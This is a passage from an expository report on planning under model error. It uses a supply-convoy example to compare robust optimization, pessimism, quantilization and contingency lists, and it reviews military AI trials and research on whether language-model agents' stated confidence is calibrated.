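|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled truck blocks the single lane | 20 | 80 | 20% | 30–60% |
| Landslide on the pass | 10 | 80 | 18% | 5–25% |
| New weight limit halves loads on the pass | 48 | 80 | 32% | 1–5% |
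| Fire destroys half the depot's stock | 48 | 40 | Never | 1–3% |

The stalled truck alone is enough to reject the pass, because its whole range lies above the threshold. The landslide's range includes the threshold, so it is worth investigating. The weight limit is too unlikely to matter. The fire would cause a serious loss, but it affects both routes, and the pass would still deliver more.

If the list has to be shortened, Dewar and colleagues suggest instead ranking assumptions by their importance multiplied by the chance that they fail. That works well for deciding what an army should worry about, but in a choice between two plans, it can rank an event that harms both above a smaller one that would change which plan is better.

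The thresholds can also show when further investigation is worthwhile. If the chance of a landslide is 15%, the pass still beats the coast road, with an average of about 82 pallets. If a survey could show for certain whether the slope would give way, the convoy could take the pass on safe days and the coast road on the others, for an average of about 93. The survey could therefore add up to 10.5 pallets, so a delay that reduced the delivery by 5 pallets would be justified if the survey were reliable.

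Adding a branch to the plan raises the threshold. If the convoy could turn back after a landslide and still deliver 60 pallets by the coast road, the deficit would fall from 70 pallets to 20, and the pass would be the better route as long as the chance of a landslide was below 43%.

Testing entries one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose three independent events each have a 7% chance, well below the 18% threshold, and any one of them would cut the pass to 10 pallets. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%, which is enough to make the coast road better. The staff should combine the probabilities of events that harm a plan in similar ways before dismissing any of them.

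### The probability that the simulator is inadequate

Even a careful list leaves out events nobody thought of. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) propose that a forecast should include the probability of a "Big Surprise", in which something the model can't represent turns out to matter. "Model-land" is their name for an imaginary world where simulations are perfect. An analyst stays in model-land by treating an event's frequency in a simulator as its probability in the real world.

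Their main example comes from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Climate models produced a range that contained 90% of their simulated temperatures for 2100, but the report's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within it. That judgment raised the estimated chance of a temperature outside the range from 10%, a figure refined through years of work on the models' statistics, to about 33%.

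Thompson and Smith argue that running more versions of the model does not solve the problem. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow into a large one, so forecasters run the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith argue that a tiny error in the model's equations can be just as damaging, which they call the Hawkmoth Effect, and that there is no comparable remedy because there is no complete set of possible equations to sample from. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues likewise argue that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises the probabilities it gives decision-makers. The philosopher Eric Winsberg and colleagues have disputed how widely the effect applies. Even if a convoy simulator is not chaotic, it can still lack a mechanism that matters.

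Records of past predictions and results partly determine whether anyone can justify a number for the chance of a surprise. Thompson and Smith call a task "weather-like" if forecasters can repeatedly check predictions against results. Suppose a planner gave a 90% range with each of its last 40 recommendations, and 12 results fell outside their ranges instead of the expected 4 or so. A user would have good reason to put the chance of the next result falling outside its range at about 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 47%.

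"Climate-like" tasks offer no such record, because the result comes too late or the situation is new, so the number has to come from experts. Thompson (2024), in slides also titled *Escape from Model Land*, says that confidence in a model built on assumptions rests on expert judgment of how good those assumptions are. A skeptic can reply that the experts often built the model and may overlook the same things it leaves out. *Pragmatic Bayes* argues that once forecasters know their whole class of models is inadequate, they cannot work out the probability that a perfectly rational reasoner would assign. On this view, "a one-third chance of a surprise" is closer to an expression of unease than to a calculation.

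Thompson and Smith have a strong answer. Anyone who leaves the number out and presents a simulator's probabilities as real-world probabilities has implicitly set the chance that the simulator is inadequate at zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate. Their answer shows that some allowance is necessary, but not how large it should be.

Break-even probabilities make the dispute matter less for a particular decision. The next table covers the case where the simulator is badly wrong about the pass and right about the other routes.

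| If the simulator is wrong, the pass delivers | Coast road better above | River better above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 43% | 20% |
| 35 | 25% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 0 | 16% | 7% |

Two experts who put the chance that the simulator is inadequate at 25% and 50% disagree a great deal, but both should prefer the river in every row. Anyone defending the pass would have to argue that a simulator backed by four trips has less than about a 10% chance of being badly wrong. A planner can report these thresholds even when it can't justify a single probability. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the planner should tell the user that the choice depends on this disagreement.

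### What the Air Force trials measured

Recent US military trials show that results can look precise while leaving out much of what a commander needs to know. In the Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software proposes candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action.

In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 tested software that matches weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account, quoted in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests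 Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The general said the software took roughly 8 seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That makes the software about 400 times faster per plan, but the general added that not all of its plans were completely viable.

Later in 2025, DASH 3 covered longer plans, such as how a bomber should approach a target and what support it needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, gives these results.

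| | Best AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |

The gain in speed is large enough to be convincing. The viability figures are harder to interpret because the account gives neither the judges' criteria nor the number of plans they judged. It also compares the best tools with typical human performance, so the optimizer's curse may inflate the tools' figure. If all seven teams had tools that truly produced viable plans 90% of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the best tool would score about 97% on average. A true rate of 90% would still be far above 48%, so the curse could not explain the whole difference, but a commander shouldn't expect 97% from the winning tool next time.

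Viability also depends on what the test included. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay. This is a sensible way to handle a known omission, but it tests the plans only against weather effects that somebody thought to announce. One officer who took part described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The organizers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. In other recent Air Force tests, by contrast, planning algorithms made subtle errors (Breaking Defense, 2026), which are the kind that a person in a hurry is most likely to miss.

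Speed can make that review harder. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need 100 hours to check 6,000 of them.

Trials in 2026 have continued to emphasize speed. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in another battle management experiment. In an official summary from September 2026, Henley writes that the latest DASH experiment, which ran for two weeks, showed that such teamwork can significantly shorten the time from finding a target to striking it. For high-stakes recommendations, a more informative trial would use a stated rule for deciding whether a plan is viable, judges who don't know which plans came from AI, and an opponent who is free to respond.

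### Opponents who adapt

A landslide doesn't become more likely because a convoy chooses the pass. An ambush may, which makes any fixed estimate of its probability unreliable.

Suppose a convoy delivers 80 pallets by the coast road or 88 by river, and an ambush on either route reduces the delivery by 60. The enemy can ambush only one route each day. Past records show an ambush on each route on 5% of days, so the planner predicts an average of 77 pallets by the coast road and 85 by river. It sends every convoy by river. The enemy notices and waits there every day, and deliveries fall to 28 pallets. The records and the calculation were correct, but the 5% rate came from a time when convoys were spread over several routes, and the planner changed that by sending them all by river.

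| Convoy's choice | Enemy ambushes coast road | Enemy ambushes river |
|---|---|---|
| Always coast road | 20 | 80 |
| Always river | 88 | 28 |
| Coin toss each day | 54 | 54 |

Choosing the route by coin toss delivers an average of 54 pallets whichever route the enemy ambushes, provided the enemy can't learn the result in advance. The best fixed route guarantees only 28. Randomizing therefore helps against an opponent in a way it doesn't against the weather. The average of 54 still depends on the enemy being able to ambush only one route a day. Robust optimization also plans against an adversary, but one limited to the options in the uncertainty set. A real enemy may do something outside that set, such as blowing up a bridge that the simulator treats as permanent.

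An enemy that can guess which simulator the planner uses can also exploit the planner's search, by finding the conditions in which the simulator is most wrong and then creating them. An error that occurred on 1% of past days may then occur every day. Dewar and colleagues warn that an opponent may also send false messages to trigger a signpost. A signpost that is hard to fake, such as the movement of a large fuel depot, is safer than an intercepted radio call.

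Millennium Challenge 2002, a war game that US Joint Forces Command ran with about 13,500 participants, is the best-known example of how a test can suppress such behavior. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side. His forces sent orders by motorcycle messenger so the American side could not intercept them by radio. They then struck first with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

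The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted the enemy side, ordering it to switch on radars that the Americans could destroy and forbidding it to attack certain aircraft. Van Riper stepped down as commander of the enemy forces in protest. In its final report, the command acknowledged that the controllers had constrained the enemy so tightly that the outcome was scripted.

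Restoring the fleet was defensible because there were other ideas to test and thousands of people would otherwise have had little to do. But once the enemy had to follow a script, the American side's later success was not evidence that its plan would work against an opponent free to choose its own actions. The loss of the fleet was the informative result because it revealed assumptions about how the enemy would communicate and when it would attack.

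War games are now starting to use AI as well. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes a two-week game in March 2026 with more than 150 participants. AI could let staffs play many more games, but if the simulated enemy follows fixed rules, a planner can learn to beat those rules. That would inflate its win rate in the same way as the 95 in the mountain pass example. A staff that reports a win rate should also report whether the opponent could change its approach between games, and how the plan did against people trying to beat it.

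### Incomplete lists and boilerplate

No list of contingencies is ever complete. Dewar and colleagues, who developed assumption-based planning, write that planners can't know when they have found every assumption, though repeating the exercise improves their chances. They consider it worse to neglect the most important assumptions already found than to miss one in a single round. Dewar recommends presenting the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages newcomers to add anything obvious that everyone else missed.

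Two teams that list contingencies separately can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's items. If it also found half of all the contingencies, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to overlook the same obscure items, but it is still better than assuming that a long list is nearly complete.

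A list can also be so long that people stop reading it. A recommendation with 60 warnings may protect its author from blame without helping the user decide. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit on the number of assumptions, but remark that "2,000 is clearly too many". A better rule is to put an entry on the first page only if it could change the decision, meaning that its plausible range of probabilities reaches the break-even point, alone or together with similar entries. By that rule, the convoy's first page would include the stalled truck and the landslide, and the weight limit and the fire would go in an appendix. Each first-page entry should name the signpost, the person watching it and the action that follows.

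The staff should keep the appendix, because they can be wrong about which events are too unlikely to matter. For decades, US Army planners relied on the assumption that large forces would remain in Europe. Dewar and colleagues point out that the disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible way for that assumption to fail, and a staff shortening its list might well have deleted it. They advise planners to shorten a list only together with the organization's leaders, who will bear the consequences of any omission.

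## Which method fits which kind of error

A staff with a simulator, records of 520 trips and a list of omitted events can apply each of these methods to the convoy, but the recommended route depends on the method.

| Method | What it takes as given | Choice | Figure it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Normal conditions, exact scores | Mountain pass | 95 pallets |
| Max-min | Any of three conditions, exact scores | Coast road | At least 70 |
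| Minimax regret | Any of three conditions, exact scores | River | At most 12 below the best route |
| Pessimism, constant of 40 | Normal conditions, uncertain averages | Rail | Low estimate of 80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Scores nearly right on average over past trips | Rail 60%, river 30%, pass 10% | Average score of 86.3 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The choices differ because each method allows for a different error, and the maximizer allows for none.

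### What each method protects against

In the next table, "guarantee" means a proved limit on the loss that holds if the method's input is correct. "Partial" means the method often reduces the harm but sets no limit on it.

| | Robust optimization | Pessimism | Quantilization | Listing omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input needed** | A set of conditions | Counts of past cases | A trusted base and its average hidden cost | Experts' time |
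| Random estimation error | Partial | Guarantee | Partial | None |
| Parameters known within ranges | Guarantee | None | Partial | Partial |
| Thin data | Partial | Guarantee | Partial | Partial |
| Distorted data | Partial | None | Guarantee | Partial |
| Missing events | None | None | Guarantee | Partial |
| Adaptive opponent | Guarantee | None | None | Partial |

Pessimism keeps its guarantee against random error even when the search covers very many plans. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the penalty grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans. Scaled to the convoy, with a 5% chance of error, the constant is about 68 for four routes and about 121 for a million plans.

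How much data a pessimistic planner needs depends on what it has to report. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) ranks the usual assumptions about past records by strength. The strongest requires records of every action in every situation that some policy could reach. A planner needs this to evaluate many policies at once. The weakest requires only that the records cover what one optimal policy would do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic planner can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Good records of rail can therefore justify recommending rail, but the planner would need good records of the other routes too before it could give reliable figures for all four.

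Quantilization has a guarantee against distorted data because its limit doesn't depend on the source of the error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes a version that picks at random among all options with recorded scores at or above a threshold. Suppose 20 plans have scores of at least 80 pallets, and at most two of those scores are corrupt. Even if the two plans with corrupt scores deliver nothing, the random choice delivers at least 72 pallets on average. A maximizer might pick one of those two plans and deliver none. But the guarantee requires knowing how many scores could be corrupt, and in the insulin records, binning reversed most of the pairs that Frost and colleagues counted.

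The guarantee also requires a base distribution with little hidden harm. The post *when to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget some failures when they write a score, but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This is a reason to trust the score on routine plans, but it is little evidence about rare disasters.

An adaptive opponent undermines that trust, because the average hidden cost of past trips no longer applies once the enemy moves its ambushes. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways optimizing a score can go wrong: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They tend to appear in that order as optimization gets stronger. The optimizer's curse is of the regressional kind. The adversarial kind is especially hard to find by testing, because an opponent has reason to hold back until the tests are over. Robust optimization gives a guarantee against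 an opponent, but only for the moves in its uncertainty set.

The other methods depend on listing what the model leaves out, although the list itself provides no guarantees. For example, robust optimization can't protect a convoy against landslides until someone adds landslides to the uncertainty set.

### How the methods are related

Pessimism is robust optimization with a particular uncertainty set. Let r(a) be the recorded average for route a, b(a) its penalty and m(a) its true average. The set contains every combination of true averages in which each m(a) lies between r(a) − b(a) and r(a) + b(a). Then

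max over a of [min over m of m(a)] = max over a of [r(a) − b(a)].

A route's result depends only on its own average, so the adversary sets that average to its lower limit. The right-hand side is the lower-confidence-bound rule. With a constant of 40, the intervals are 78 to 82 for the coast road, 80 to 88 for rail, 78 to 98 for the river and 75 to 115 for the pass. Both methods choose rail because it has the highest lower limit.

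The equivalence holds for max-min but not for minimax regret. With the same intervals, the mountain pass is the best choice under minimax regret. At worst, the pass averages 75 when the river would have averaged 98, a regret of 23. Rail could average 80 when the pass would have averaged 115, a regret of 35. Thin data raise the upper end of an interval as well as lowering the lower end, and a higher upper end can increase the regret of choosing another route. If the trucks can carry only 100 pallets, the pass can't average more than that, and rail has the smallest worst-case regret, 20.

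For plans that mix routes, the shape of the set also matters because it determines which errors can occur together. A convoy split equally between rail and the river would average 79 pallets if both routes were at their lower limits. If only one route could be at its lower limit, the split would average at least 81, which is better than the guarantee for either route alone. Subtracting a full penalty for every uncertain quantity is therefore more cautious than necessary when the errors are unlikely to occur together.

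Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extend the link to courses of action. Some methods learn only from actions in the records. These solve a max-min problem in which every unrecorded action may bring the lowest possible reward from then on. Methods that subtract a penalty solve a softer problem, in which the adversary may change the model but pays for doing so. If the adversary pays α per unit of KL divergence from the estimated model, the worst case is approximately

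average value − variance / (2α).

For example, if the value of what happens next has a standard deviation of 20 pallets and α is 50, the penalty is 4 pallets. A lower α makes the adversary stronger and the planner more cautious.

A well-chosen uncertainty set doesn't have to make the planner more cautious than its confidence level requires. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, as the amount of data grows, its distributionally robust method gives the least conservative lower confidence bound of any method with the same significance level.

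Quantilization also solves a worst-case problem, in which the adversary can give each plan any nonnegative hidden cost, as long as the average cost over the base distribution is at most k. Carey writes this as a max-min problem in which the planner chooses the probability of each plan. A quantilizer can lose up to k/q, so the best q maximizes the average score minus k/q. For the convoy, the best q depends on k as follows.

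| Average hidden cost of past trips, k | Choice with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 pallets | Always the pass |
| 0.07 to 0.23 | River 75%, pass 25% |
| 0.23 to 1.15 | Rail 83%, river 13%, pass 4% |
| Above 1.15 | Copy the dispatchers |

A difference of about one pallet in the average hidden cost is enough to move the planner from maximizing to imitating, so the estimate of k deserves at least as much attention as the scores.

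Researchers developed quantilization mainly for faulty goals, but it also applies to faulty simulators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in which the model is right and the reward function is wrong. However, some faulty goals have no counterpart among faulty models.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects worst-case planning with regularized planning, which penalizes a policy for departing from a reference policy. The adversary may choose any true reward that has a stated correlation, r, with the score under the reference policy. Rescale the scores so that under the reference policy they average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Apart from constants that don't affect the ranking, the worst case is then

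r × s − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − s²),

where s is the new policy's average score. The term χ² measures its departure from the reference policy: take the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each outcome, subtract 1, square the result, and average under the reference policy. Maximizing this expression maximizes a lower limit on the true improvement over the reference policy.

The weak point is the correlation, because one rare plan can reverse its sign. If all four convoy scores were exact, the correlation over past trips would be 1. If stalled trucks cut deliveries through the pass from 95 pallets to 35, the correlation would be about −0.2, even though only 1% of trips used the pass. A planner that assumed a high correlation because the scores were accurate on common routes would then wrongly favor the pass.

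### What the disagreement tells the decision-maker

The methods agree most clearly about the mountain pass. It has the worst result in a flood, the largest regret over the three conditions and the lowest of the low estimates. The quantilizer still picks it one time in ten, but only because it relies on the order of the scores. A commander can reject the pass without deciding whether floods or thin data are the greater worry. If the methods had agreed in favor of the pass, that would have been weaker evidence, because they all use the same simulator.

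The choice among the other three routes depends on facts that the commander may know better than the planner. The coast road makes sense if a hospital must have 70 pallets whatever happens. It is a poor choice for maximizing the average, because its average is the highest of the three only if the chance of normal conditions is below 9%.

The choice between rail and the river depends mainly on the chance of a fuel shortage. If floods are impossible, rail delivers more on average when that chance is above about 29%. But the river's normal score comes from only 16 trips, and correcting the normal scores by shrinkage lowers the threshold to about 5%. The commander can't tell from the present records whether rail is better only when shortages are common or even when they are rare, so more river trips would help more than a longer search.

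A planner that averaged the methods' recommendations or took a vote among them would hide these questions. Max-min and pessimism are both cautious, but the user can't learn from their votes whether the hospital has a minimum need or how often fuel runs short.

### Combining the methods

The methods work best in an order that lets each step use the results of the one before.

1. List the omitted events, add those that matter to the simulator, and drop plans that fail the break-even test.
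2. Build the uncertainty set from the remaining events and parameter ranges, recording which can occur together.
3. Correct each score once for thin data, by shrinkage or by a penalty.
4. Choose by max-min if there is a minimum to meet, by minimax regret if there isn't, or by the average if good probabilities are available.
5. If there is a trusted base distribution, limit how far the choice can depart from it.
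6. Rescore the chosen plan in a simulator that played no part in the earlier steps.

In the convoy example, the list rules out the pass because of the stalled trucks. Without the pass, the coast road is also best under minimax regret, so the two robust rules now agree. After the penalties are subtracted from the scores in all three conditions, the worst result is 68 pallets for the coast road, 58 for the river and 56 for rail. The 68 includes deductions for both a flood and random error in the averages, because these are separate doubts. But it assumes that the flood scores are based on as many trips as the normal ones. If only 25 of the coast road's 400 trips were made during floods, the penalty on its flood score would be 8 pallets instead of 2, and its worst result would be 62.

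Analysts can easily count the same doubt twice. Suppose one analyst replaces each normal score with its low estimate to allow for the small number of trips. A colleague then treats these estimates as normal scores, builds confidence intervals around them from the same trips, and applies max-min.

Subtracting the penalty twice has the same effect as doubling the constant from 40 to 80. Rail's figure falls from 80 pallets to 76, level with the coast road's, although nobody has learned anything new about either route. Applying the full penalty after shrinkage is a similar mistake. After shrinkage, the standard deviation of the pass's true average is about 4.5 pallets, so a penalty of two standard deviations should be 9 pallets, not 20.

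A penalty for uncertainty and a limit on departure from past choices can use the same records without counting a doubt twice. The penalty allows for chance in the recorded averages, while the limit allows for errors that more trips of the same kind would not reveal. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 applies both if it ranks the routes by their low estimates. It then always chooses rail, because rail ranks first and makes up more than 10% of past trips, so it uses rail 5.3 times as often as the dispatchers did. If the hidden loss from the dispatchers' choices averaged 0.6 pallets, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most about 3.2 pallets.

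Yu and colleagues criticize a method that keeps a language model's whole distribution of responses close to the base model's, because it restrains all unusual responses equally, including better ones. Their method avoids this by penalizing each response separately. But that penalty detects only responses that look unusual, so limiting the whole distribution is still useful where familiar-looking plans may contain errors.

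### The cost of excess caution

Suppose normal conditions have an 85% chance, a flood 10% and a fuel shortage 5%. The coast road delivers 78.6 pallets on average and the river 85.6. Choosing the coast road raises the worst result from 68 pallets to 70 but delivers 7 fewer on average. That trade is hard to justify unless the hospital needs the full 70.

Pessimism does even more harm when a decision recurs, because a pessimistic policy keeps avoiding poorly recorded options that might be valuable, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Ni and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between two options, repeated 100 times. One succeeds half the time, and the records contain no trials of the other. With a large enough penalty, the planner never tries the unknown option. A planner that instead averages over the plausible models tries it briefly and keeps it if it does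 better. This second planner loses a little when the unknown option is worse and gains much more when it is clearly better.

Ni and colleagues then tested this second kind of planner on simulated robots that run, hop and walk, adding increasingly strong penalties. Higher scores are better.

| Penalty strength | 12 D4RL datasets | 9 NeoRL datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
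| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Strong penalties hurt on average but helped in some cases. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. As a safeguard, the planner without penalties still stopped each simulated run when its models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the records.

Whether caution helped depended largely on the quality and variety of the data. Over 33 datasets, the planner without penalties was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 whose data were poor or moderately varied, but on only 3 of the 15 that recorded fairly good behavior with little variety. Hospital and dispatch records are usually closer to the second kind, so these results support pessimism there. Ni and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by its performance in the true environment, as is common in such tests. A planner with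 one convoy to send can't do this, and it has no later trips on which to make up the losses from an experiment.

### When waiting is dangerous

A cautious planner often treats inaction as the safe option. Suppose it recommends a route only if the low estimate is at least 85 pallets. The low estimates for the four routes run from 75 to 80, so the planner recommends none of them and the convoy stays at the depot. If waiting a day means that only 65 pallets arrive in time, that is 15 fewer than the low estimate for rail.

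The remedy is to add "wait" as a fifth plan and judge it by the same standards as the others. If the estimate of 65 pallets for waiting comes from four past delays, it gets the same 20-pallet penalty as the pass, which lowers it to 45. The score must also include the harm caused by waiting. If it counted only lost trucks, waiting would have the best worst case even while the hospital ran out of supplies, because trucks at the depot avoid the risks of the mountain road.

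In medicine, inaction often means continuing the usual treatment. A new treatment therefore has to be compared with what the usual one will probably do for this patient now, not with its average over everyone who has received it. In the invented vasopressin case, the new treatment failed the hospital's test because its low estimate of 56% was below the usual treatment's average of 62%. But if the patient is getting worse on norepinephrine alone, and only 40% of such patients survive on it, vasopressin passes, provided the 56% estimate still applies to them.

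Quantilization can also favor delay. If dispatchers usually waited in past emergencies, waiting makes up much of the base distribution, and the guarantee doesn't protect against harm that those delays regularly caused.

Waiting is still sensible if the information arrives soon enough. In the earlier example, a reliable survey of the slope could add up to 10.5 pallets. If each hour of delay means 3 fewer pallets, the survey is worth waiting for only if it takes less than three and a half hours. The staff should therefore set a deadline and name the route the convoy will take if no answer has come by then. The convoy can also start on steps the remaining routes share, such as loading the trucks or driving to the town where the coast road and the river divide, so that less time is lost.

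## Whether a language model's stated confidence can be relied on

Many planners are now language models that write their own recommendations. Such a planner might add "90% confident" to its choice of the river, but it generates that figure as text, like the rest of the recommendation, and need not base it on the simulator, the trip records or any of the methods above. To find out whether such figures are reliable, someone has to compare the planner's earlier ones with how those plans turned out.

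### Four ways to obtain a figure

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model its own answer and asks for a number from 0 to 100, known as verbalized confidence. Other researchers ask before the model starts work, when it has seen only the task.

Another way to measure a language model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to every possible next word. A method called P(True) prompts the model to label a proposed answer true or false, and uses the probability of "true" as the model's confidence in that answer.

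Researchers can also give the model the same problem many times and count how often its answers agree. If the answer is the river in nine of ten runs, agreement is 90%. As with several simulators, the answers can all share the same mistake.

Finally, a separate judge can read the finished plan and estimate its chance of success. The judge may be a different model, or the same model with different instructions.

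None of these methods is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the first three on 50 hard science questions. Correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True), and the differences could easily be due to chance. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model gave a readable number only three times. Those numbers averaged 92%, although the model solved very few of the problems. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which method looks better can depend on how researchers measure the comparison, even when the answers are identical. A planner's record under one method and wording therefore may not apply to another.

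### Scoring the figures

A planner is calibrated if the plans it gives a 70% chance succeed 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better. Suppose three planners each gave a separate probability for each of five convoys delivering at least 80 pallets, and only the first three convoys did.

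| | Stated for the three successes | Stated for the two failures | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 90% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Planner B | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Planner C | 80% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

For planner A, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 1.65, and dividing by five gives 0.33. This is worse than the 0.25 that planner A would have scored by stating an uninformative 50% every time.

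The last column shows the average gap between stated probability and success rate when forecasts are grouped by their stated probability. Planner B gets a perfect score on this measure, although its forecasts did not indicate which convoys would fail. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) therefore also reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for planners A and B, no better than guessing, and 1 for planner C.

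If a plan's true chance of success is q and the planner states p, its expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The planner can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The expected calibration error is not proper, because a planner can do well on it by always stating the overall success rate.

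### Agents' predictions of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, after it, and when told to look for bugs in the finished work.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
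|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates after the work had a Brier score of 0.40 (lower is better), while stating 35% for every task would have scored 0.23. Looking for bugs improved the model's score to 0.31, but lowered its estimates by about as much for good work as for bad, so it added no information about which tasks had failed. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad work than for good, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

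Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Newer models are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours allowed for each. The models could test their work on some cases but were scored on hidden ones. Similarly, a planner may test a plan in a simulator before somebody carries it out. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100. The ranges they gave as 80% likely to contain the true score contained it only 55% of the time.

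Most of this error came from the step between testing and use. The models' work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the available ones, but the models predicted a drop of only 5.5 points. When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, instructions to validate each change led to final scores no better than those with a neutral instruction.

Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 points, while two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. In one case, a small model judging its own 32 attempts scored 31 as successes when only one had worked.

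The reliability of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the model is asked for it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models state their confidence after every step of long web searches. Confidence stated at the end separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of confidence averaged above 0.60, probably in part because the models often abandoned one line of search for another. A planner should therefore not report its confidence in a half-finished plan. The good result at the end may depend on the task, since confidence stated at the end of Kaddour and colleagues' software tasks had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

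Some models make better decisions after experiencing failure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could solve about half of them. All the models stayed overconfident, but several learned to accept fewer contracts and earned more.

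Models sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents predicted how long they would take, and GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were about three times too long. A correction for one kind of forecast can therefore make another kind worse.

### Missing information and unfamiliar ground

A model's confidence should fall when its evidence gets weaker, but it often falls very little. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting the number of frames a model saw from 18 to 6 changed its confidence by less than 6%. But the error rate at a given level of confidence stayed similar, so six frames may often have been enough. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no significant effect.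 So a planner with two contradictory reports about the pass might be as confident as one with two matching reports.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. Warnings that details might be missing barely changed the models' accuracy, but the questions stayed the same, so there was little reason for confidence to fall either. A more revealing version of the test replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information", and some models kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. The equivalent for the convoy would be a brief in which every route is closed.

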